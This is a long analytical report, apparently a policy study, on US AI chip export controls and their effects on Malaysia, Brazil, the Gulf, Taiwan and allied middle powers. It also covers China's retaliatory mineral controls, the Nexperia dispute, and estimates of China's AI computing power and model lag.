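Both countries face the same licence requirement as Malaysia. Thai officials did not comment on the 2025 draft rule. The Kimi K3 case gives Washington an unusually specific complaint about Thailand, but it concerns the use of servers that stayed in the country, so reexport controls like Malaysia's would not have prevented it.

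Indonesia has fewer data centres at stake but wants AI systems under national control, and its telephone companies have started to buy chips for them. A rule that exempts American owners puts these projects at a disadvantage. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia also told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries. In the short term, Thai and Indonesian buyers therefore faced something closer to a ban than to a licence requirement.

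### Brazil

According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), the American government cited the rapid growth of Brazil's data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business as its reasons for listing the country. It did not accuse Brazil of deliberately sending chips to China. Fedasiuk calls Brazil the outlier among the five and suggests that its weaker rules on disclosing who runs a company could be part of the explanation, but none of these reasons is evidence that chips have gone missing.

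Brazil's government stressed that the rule was not a ban and set up a task force under two ministers to study its effects. Officials were not greatly worried at first, but the government has considered contesting the rule or negotiating, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. Officials also recognised that Brazil had little bargaining power because the United States controlled the supply of chips.

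The Brazilian software industry association, ABES, objected that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips for their Brazilian data centres without a licence, while Brazilian competitors have to apply for one and wait. Local providers therefore can't promise customers such as banks a date for delivering computing power, as the American companies can. ABES also worries about universities that need their own machines.

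The rule arrived while the government was preparing Redata, its tax incentives for data centres. One large project, at Pecém in the state of Ceará, is linked to ByteDance. It might qualify for the exception for recommender systems if it were used only to rank TikTok videos, but not if ByteDance also trained or ran chatbots there. Neither ABES nor the government has estimated how much investment is at risk, and the amount depends largely on how fast BIS processes applications.

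### The Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had the most to offer in return for chips. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42, an Emirati technology company, would build. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42, if approved, could have bought 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years.

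In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than two and a half times its annual economic output. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. Pledges of this size include purchases and projects that might have happened anyway, so they are a poor measure of how much investment the United States gained in return for the chips.

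Chip deliveries lagged behind the announced deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting conditions. G42's authorisation covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement. Microsoft, which was further ahead, said that month that it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had licences for another 60,400.

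In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members can use more licence exceptions, and allowed named parties there to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). BIS's stated reasons included the UAE's support for American military operations, its commitment to effective export controls and its commercial ties with the United States (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

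Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) says that recipients in the UAE can get chips without a licence only if BIS has approved them by name, although some press reports said the whole country was exempt. Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list, but they must accept American scrutiny. Global Trade Alert's *Enhanced export licensing treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives an end date of 6 April 2027 for at least one part of the new treatment, so the UAE may soon have to negotiate again.

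A practical reason to treat the Gulf more generously than Southeast Asia is that a few large campuses with known owners are easier to inspect than hundreds of small buyers and resellers. But inspections do not address the larger worry about the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment argued that generous deals would move a strategic industry to states that do not share American interests, and that Washington should at least require those states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chips.

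### Taiwan

Taiwan builds many of the servers that the other countries buy, and it was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted organisations, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to export controlled technology to them. This gave Taiwan its own legal basis for a policy that TSMC had followed under American pressure since 2020.

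A list of forbidden customers doesn't help much when the paperwork names a different buyer. In the Keelung smuggling case, customs officers stopped fewer than half of the servers. According to GZERO Media, Nvidia and Super Micro, which both had employees among the defendants, often leave checks on buyers to local salespeople, who have a reason to want the sale.

Washington did not add Taiwan to the five high-risk countries, although the alleged Super Micro scheme also sent servers through Taiwan. Taiwan's prosecutions may have helped it avoid being added. The United States would also find it hard to impose a burdensome licence system on the place that makes most of its AI chips.

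### Who should do the policing?

American officials have good reason to say that chips are being diverted through host countries. Johari himself said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported AI chips and later re-exported them. For years Malaysia approved data centres without asking who would use them, and it profited from the investment. Stricter checks would have driven some customers to a neighbouring country, so no government in the region had much reason to be the first to impose them.

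The host countries reply that they have to enforce, at their own expense, rules they did not write. Renting chips to a Chinese company broke no Malaysian law, and until November 2026 it was mostly lawful under BIS's published advice. Malaysia now has to create a register, inspect sites and question operators who signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, while American-owned competitors keep their easier access to chips.

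On 1 December Johari told Parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and said he had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia could have collected this information itself by requiring importers to register, as it now plans to do. But BIS can obtain sales records from Nvidia, and it will receive monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned data centres in Malaysia. It could share the relevant parts with little effort, which would let Malaysian customs check whether the chips are still there.

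When Finland tightened its controls in 1987, it got faster American licences in return. Malaysia and Singapore have only an assurance that BIS will take cooperation into account. The UAE obtained better terms, but it could also offer military cooperation and a very large investment pledge, which a country cannot match by improving its customs service.

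## Lost sales, retaliation and the options of middle powers

Export controls cost third countries money in four ways. Their companies lose sales in China, and Chinese retaliation can cut off supplies they need. Companies also pay for lawyers and customer checks, and their long-term plans depend on permissions another government can withdraw. Economists have measured the lost sales fairly well. The evidence on the other costs is mostly individual cases, many involving businesses that have little to do with AI, such as carmakers.

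### Who loses the sales

The most detailed study is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines 156 US suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS put on the Entity List or two similar lists between 2010 and 2022. Adjusted for movements in the wider market, the suppliers' shares lost an average of 2.5 percent in the 20 days after a listing, or $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them.

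In the three years after BIS listed one of their Chinese customers, suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and they employed 6.6 percent fewer people. These estimates come from comparing them with companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to China, but not to listed customers. The affected suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably for fear that those customers would pass goods on. They did not make up for the losses by finding new customers in the United States or allied countries.

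The $130 billion is a one-time fall in market value, which reflects what investors expected, so it can't be compared with a year's lost sales. The total also depends heavily on the largest companies. A 2.5 percent loss worth $857 million implies an average company worth about $34 billion, and the total would be smaller if the biggest companies' shares fell by less than the average. The share-price data end in 2022, before most of the AI chip controls could have had much effect. The study also doesn't put a value on any gain in security.

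Some of the lost business went to other countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese companies earned more revenue after the listings, especially those in countries allied with the United States.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses customs data from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares exports to China of products that the United States had restricted with trade in other products and with other destinations. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the other main suppliers rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan, but Taiwan's exports of chips and equipment fell.

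The controls may not have caused all of that increase. China was subsidising new chip factories at the same time and would have bought more tools anyway. Its companies were also stockpiling before Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, so some sales may just have been made earlier. Still, the data do not support the idea that allied toolmakers lost sales in the first years of the controls.

Suppliers of ordinary parts can lose sales when a customer can no longer get a restricted part from someone else. *The ripple beyond borders*, by Hayakawa and Ito, studies 17 Japanese companies that were major suppliers to Huawei. Their products were not the advanced chips that the United States had restricted, but Huawei needed fewer Japanese components if it could not get those chips for its phones. The suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020 compared with those of similar companies. Exports by the suppliers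 that did the most research were still lower in 2021, perhaps because they had designed their parts for Huawei and needed time to adapt them for others. The suppliers' total sales held steady or rose, but these were large, productive companies, and the data end in 2021, when demand for electronics was unusually strong.

Allies might gain sales by staying out of US chip controls. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a hypothetical ban on all US chip sales to China. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip controls. It estimates that US firms would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year, and that companies in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion between them. Those gains would shrink or disappear if the allies imposed the same ban.

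Foreign companies may also lose sales of unrestricted chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers have turned to domestic suppliers since 2022, most visibly for older chip types. The controls gave them a reason to switch, but Beijing had been promoting domestic chips for years.

### Compliance and changing permissions

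Bosch's fine over its sales to Huawei shows how hard the rules can be for a foreign company to follow. Two of its subsidiaries made the products in Germany. According to Miller & Chevalier, the products came under American law because essential equipment in the plants was a product of American technology. BIS said Bosch's compliance team in 2020 was too small and inexperienced to deal with the new rule.

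The Affiliates Rule would add to exporters' compliance work if it returned in January 2027. National Law Review explains that exporters can now check a buyer's name against a government list, but under the rule they would also have to find out who owns the buyer. Much of the cost is the same for a small order as for a large one. A compliance specialist who costs €200,000 a year would take 2 percent of revenue at a company with €10 million in sales, but a negligible share at Bosch. There is no good public estimate of what third countries spend on this work.

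The harm from depending on American permission is even harder to measure, because it often consists of projects that companies delay or never start. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that frequent changes in American policy make planning difficult for countries in the supply chain, including the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The restrictions were later lifted, but a foreign company that had built its products on those models would have had good reason to look for a second supplier.

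### How China's countermeasures reach other countries

China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. It has increasingly used licences to control their export, as the United States does with chips.

| Date | Chinese measure | Effect on third countries | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Buyers everywhere need permission | In force |
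| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Foreign companies may not pass Chinese supplies to American buyers | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers and uses |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Buyers everywhere need permission | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls | Some sales between two foreign countries need Chinese permission | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
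| October 2026 | Proposed controls on 23 AI technologies | Foreign companies may need permission to host the largest Chinese models | Draft, but exporters must already register |

China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, which is used in radar and power chips, and most of its germanium, which is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August 2023, the first month in which exporting them required a licence. Trade then resumed, but a German lens maker now needed Beijing's approval to buy Chinese germanium, even if it had no American customers.

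China's December 2024 ban on critical mineral exports to the United States was widely seen as retaliation, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Reuters found in 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban, which suggests that Chinese supplies were being smuggled to the United States through third countries.

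China's licensing rules for rare-earth exports in April 2025 followed President Trump's new tariffs, so their costs should not be blamed on the chip controls. However, they show how much damage such a measure can do. In June 2025 the European car-parts association CLEPA said that several plants and production lines had stopped because China had approved only about a quarter of licence applications.

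On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced much broader controls. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to ship certain goods made with Chinese inputs between foreign countries, as O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) describes. For some products, the requirement would have applied if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value.

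If a Dutch company sold a €60 million machine to Taiwan, Chinese rare earths worth €60,000 could have brought the sale under Chinese law, whereas the usual American threshold for controlled parts would be €15 million. China also planned to review each sale of rare earths for making advanced chips or chipmaking tools individually. *China's new export control regulations*, published by Geopolitechs, describes the underlying Chinese law as a version of the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules.

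Beijing suspended the October rules in November 2025, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed a truce that also suspended the Affiliates Rule. Both suspensions now run to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Companies in other countries could therefore face both sets of rules if the talks fail.

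The October 2026 proposal applies the same approach to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 40 new entries on China's list of controlled technologies, of which 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need licences. The 23 AI entries include chip designs, software agents and large models. Licences would be required for some models that rank among the world's top ten and for some with at least 2 trillion parameters (a model's weights), a threshold that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds.

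Under China's proposed export curbs, models whose weights are already public would be exempt, and other open releases would get simpler licensing. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that deploying a restricted model abroad would count as an export, though licences could be automatic if the Chinese provider owns the infrastructure. A Malaysian cloud company might therefore have to wait for permission to host such a model, while Alibaba could run it in a nearby data centre of its own without waiting. China's commerce ministry says the aim is to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The proposal would also give Beijing more bargaining power, whether or not Beijing intends that.

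### The Nexperia dispute

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. In late 2023 Nexperia's managers asked the Dutch government to help the company win recognition as Dutch, because its Chinese ownership was causing trouble abroad. Its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech, resisted the necessary changes, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025).

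BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. By June 2025 American officials had reportedly told the Dutch government that Nexperia would stay under US controls unless it replaced Zhang and became more independent of Wingtech, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). The Affiliates Rule of 29 September extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia, with a 60-day grace period.

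The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952, to gain power over Nexperia's major decisions. In a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang in October and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain products, Nexperia (2025) announced. The company made many of its wafers in Europe but sent most of them to China to be cut up and packaged. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda halted production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. A dispute within Nexperia later added to the shortage. Its Chinese unit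 said the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, and the headquarters said the unit was ignoring its instructions.

China eased the ban after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government credited the agreement between the United States and China with opening the way for supplies to resume. The Dutch had held their own talks in Beijing, but they depended on a deal between two larger powers.

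The company remains divided. In February 2026 the Dutch court ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech sued in China for 8 billion yuan, and in August a Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, which denies the allegations (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). To replace lost supplies, Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

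China's export ban disrupted car production. The ban came four days after the Dutch intervention, which Beijing publicly blamed for the crisis, so it was very probably a response to that intervention.

The American role is less certain. The Dutch government said it acted because Zhang had improperly transferred money, assets and technology to a foreign company, which threatened European supplies. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal said in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that the minister's order had played no part in its decision. It also found signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy because of the threat of sanctions. The US rule therefore probably worsened the conflict inside the company and may have determined when the minister acted. The public evidence does not show that Washington asked the minister to take control.

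### The warning about Huawei's chips

A country that finds American chips too hard to obtain may consider Huawei's Ascend processors. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned that using them could also be illegal. It reasoned that Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or produce the chips, so someone should have obtained a licence to make them. American law forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that it was made or sold in violation of the export rules.

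BIS first said that using China's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated its rules, then softened this to a warning about the risk. A Malaysian data centre could therefore face American penalties for running a Chinese chip that had never entered the United States. China's commerce ministry replied that companies that helped to enforce the American measure could be breaking Chinese law, so a company in a third country could face legal threats from both governments over one purchase.

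### What a middle power can do

Japan chose to align its policy with Washington's by requiring licenses for exports of its own chipmaking tools. BIS therefore exempted Japan when it extended American law to foreign-made tools in 2024, which left Japan's trade ministry in control of those exports. South Korea, which had adopted no comparable controls, was not exempted. But Japan's exemption rests only on an American regulation, and the Match Act could end it.

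The Netherlands had more to bargain with. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines probably helped the Dutch adopt later and narrower controls than Washington wanted. But the Dutch would find it hard to turn that position into a threat. Withholding machines from American or Taiwanese factories would hurt ASML most, and the machines depend on a light source from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary.

Countries can also negotiate as a group. The EU's trade agreement with the United States in August 2025 capped American tariffs on European chips at 15 percent, a limit that smaller members could hardly have won alone. In return, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt similar security standards. But each member still issues its own export licences, so EU membership gives the Netherlands little protection when Washington presses it over ASML's exports.

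Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025, is meant to coordinate supplies of minerals, chips, energy and AI equipment among friendly countries. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and the UAE, Qatar and India joined early in 2026. The declaration is not binding and does not exempt members from export controls. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet BIS made it subject to the new licence requirement in November 2026. South Korean chipmakers still need yearly American approval to equip their factories in China. Pax Silica may eventually help its members find minerals outside China, but so far it has not given them secure access to American technology.

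Malaysia's experience shows how hard it is to buy from both sides. On 19 May 2025, less than a week after the Ascend warning, a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 Huawei AI processors as part of a national project. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry later said the government was not involved. The announcement brought Malaysia no better terms from Washington. Brazil has bought cloud services from both sides for years, but BIS cited Huawei's presence there when it imposed its licence requirement.

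Building an alternative supply takes longest, but it has reduced a country's dependence on a dominant supplier at least once. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japanese public and private investors put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company that processes rare earths in Malaysia. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade, but Japan still relied on China for almost all its supplies of some heavier rare earths.

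Advanced chips are harder to produce independently. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy state support, made its first trial transistors with a 2-nanometre process in 2025 and plans mass production in 2027. If it succeeds, Japan will no longer depend entirely on factories abroad. But Rapidus will still use American tools and a Dutch EUV machine, so its chips will be subject to American export law if they reach the performance limits.

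### Do allies pay more than their share?

American supporters of tighter controls say that US companies gave up sales while companies in allied countries took them. ChinaTalk makes this argument about servicing, which it says can provide as much as 25 percent of an allied company's income from China alone. That looks too high for ASML, whose sales in China, including new machines, made up 29.1 percent of its total in 2025. But the two statistical studies support the broader claim that US companies lost sales to allied ones in the years before the allies tightened their own rules.

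ASML's €9.5 billion of Chinese sales in 2025 equalled about 0.8 percent of Dutch economic output, while the $19 billion that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned in China was about 0.06 percent of American output. If a ban cut both countries' sales by the same share, the Dutch loss would be about 13 times larger relative to economic output. This is a rough measure, since sales include the cost of foreign parts and neither country would lose all its Chinese sales.

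Some people within a country also gain while others lose. A Dutch toolmaker may have benefited from Chinese stockpiling, while a German carmaker was hurt by a dispute over chips unrelated to AI. Combined trade figures for allies don't show these differences.

Allies share in any security benefit from the controls whether or not they bear the cost, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. This partly justifies American pressure on them. If the controls weaken China's armed forces, Japan and Taiwan probably gain more than the Netherlands, because they are much closer to a possible war. No study has put a value on the security gain, so nobody can show that a particular ally's share of the cost is fair.

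The allies have a stronger complaint about who makes the decisions. They had no vote when the United States agreed to pause its Affiliates Rule in exchange for a pause in China's rare-earth controls, although they benefited because China's pause applied worldwide. It is also hard to ask the Dutch to give up, on security grounds, their income from servicing Chinese factories while the US government stands to collect a quarter of the revenue from the AI chip sales it has approved to China.

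## Have the controls slowed China?

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, and its best models are several months behind the best American ones. Neither fact shows what the controls achieved, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

The Chinese government wanted its own chips long before October 2022. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) points out that the government's 2017 AI plan already named hardware as a weak point. Chinese companies were less keen. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. Without controls, the state would probably have kept subsidising chip factories while most companies kept buying from Nvidia.

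American companies also have more money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion expected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Much of the gap in chips would therefore probably exist even under free trade.

The controls also kept changing. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until October 2023, foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until the end of 2024 and the H20 until April 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the model is evidence about the loose early rules. Chips work for years after delivery, so a tighter rule takes time to have its full effect.

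### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published early in 2026, estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on sales figures, production estimates and guesses about hidden supply.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
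| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

The table understates legal imports because its measure ignores the H20's fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The figure for Chinese companies' chips overstates China's own chipmaking, since many of Huawei's processors contain dies that TSMC made for a front company.

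A companion ChinaTalk article started from what Chinese AI services need and also arrived at 2.8 million. It estimated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for the work it visibly does, then assumed that only 20 percent of its chips are working at any moment. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on that assumption. At 10 percent the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million.

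Official figures put China's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. That equals about 2.6 million H100s inside China if officials count 16-bit operations, or half as many if they count 8-bit operations.

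The United States has several times more computing power than China. Epoch AI used customs and production records to estimate where new computing power went between 2022 and June 2026. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, about 72 percent went to the United States. China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power. The American share was 60 to 63 percent in each year before 2025 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's figure for all of China.

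The gap between individual developers is even wider. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting rented chips. One reason is that China divides a smaller supply among dozens of developers.

### What forecasters expected of 2026

Early in 2026, some forecasters expected China to acquire computing power equivalent to about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, or roughly 800,000 H100s. They thought legally imported H200s would supply about 60 percent of this and Huawei about 25 percent, with smuggling and illegal foreign production making up the rest.

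Most of the H200s never arrived, although BIS approved large sales. The forecasters expected about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, but Epoch AI now expects it to produce 880,000. The two errors roughly cancel out, so China may end the year with about as much new computing power as the forecasters expected, but with much more of it from Huawei.

The IFP also underestimated Huawei. It estimated that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

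The Institute for Progress had also modelled two extreme policies for 2026. If Washington banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia had proposed for China, the advantage would fall below four to one. Neither policy came about, so neither estimate was tested.

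### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. The gap is smaller if Kessler meant only chips that China could make by itself, because Huawei built many of the 800,000 from TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

The mistake mattered less than it might seem. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had tested the assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips, which it called "very aggressive" and said was double the highest public estimate. At that number, Huawei would still have produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The assumption proved about right for 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because each Nvidia chip is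 far more powerful, it expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processor dies, has trouble making large ones that work. If defects fall at random across a wafer:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's 2025 processor, would yield 18 percent. A die of 400 square millimetres, the size in the new Ascend 950, would yield 35 percent. Huawei probably shrank its dies to raise the yield. Published estimates of SMIC's actual yield vary. Blablová and Rahman reported less than 50 percent in 2025, while Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate of 26 percent from September 2026. Both sources put TSMC's yield at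 90 percent.

The smaller dies made each processor weaker. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, scores about 0.5 in H100-equivalents, a third less than its predecessor, the 910C, which relied on TSMC and scores about 0.76. The 950 can also use 4-bit numbers, though, and is faster with them.

Memory is much scarcer than dies and still limits production more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Epoch AI estimates that few of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

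| Memory | Chip | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled South Korean HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before the ban took effect. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

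The main hope for replacing the stockpile is the Chinese memory maker CXMT. It has begun to make HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells HBM under its own name without disclosing who makes it.

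The shortage has raised prices. Within two months in mid-2026, Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 percent, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which a B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, it offers about 6.3 times as much. The controls are only partly to blame, because HBM is scarce everywhere.

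Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

### Progress on chipmaking tools

Chinese factories still rely mainly on foreign machines. They spent $49.6 billion on tools in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. The House Select Committee found that major foreign suppliers made $38 billion in sales to China that year. Chinese toolmakers therefore probably had less than a quarter of the market, though the committee's figure includes servicing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies,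 so their share should rise.

Lithography remains the weakest area. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, but Heffernan notes that no factory has put it to use. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a scanner from another Shanghai company. That December, Reuters described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that could produce the required light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

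Until such machines work in a factory, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several exposures with the scanners it already owns. Its latest process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. SMIC is still expanding, and aims to raise output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Much of this expansion depends on stockpiled foreign machines.

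Huawei also plans to avoid the lithography limit by stacking one processor die on another. US and allied rules mostly don't control the bonding machines that factories can use for this. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Huawei began with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't plan a stacked AI processor until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one.

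### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months to Epoch AI's estimate, which dates models by public release, because American labs often keep their strongest models private for longer than Chinese labs do.

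The gap looks smaller in casual use. On Arena, a site where people compare two answers and vote for the better one, the leading American model scored only 2.7 percent higher than the leading Chinese one in March 2026. Many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models. The difference was plainer on harder work, where a joint assessment by the American and British governments found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the latest American models. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a July interview from the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model.

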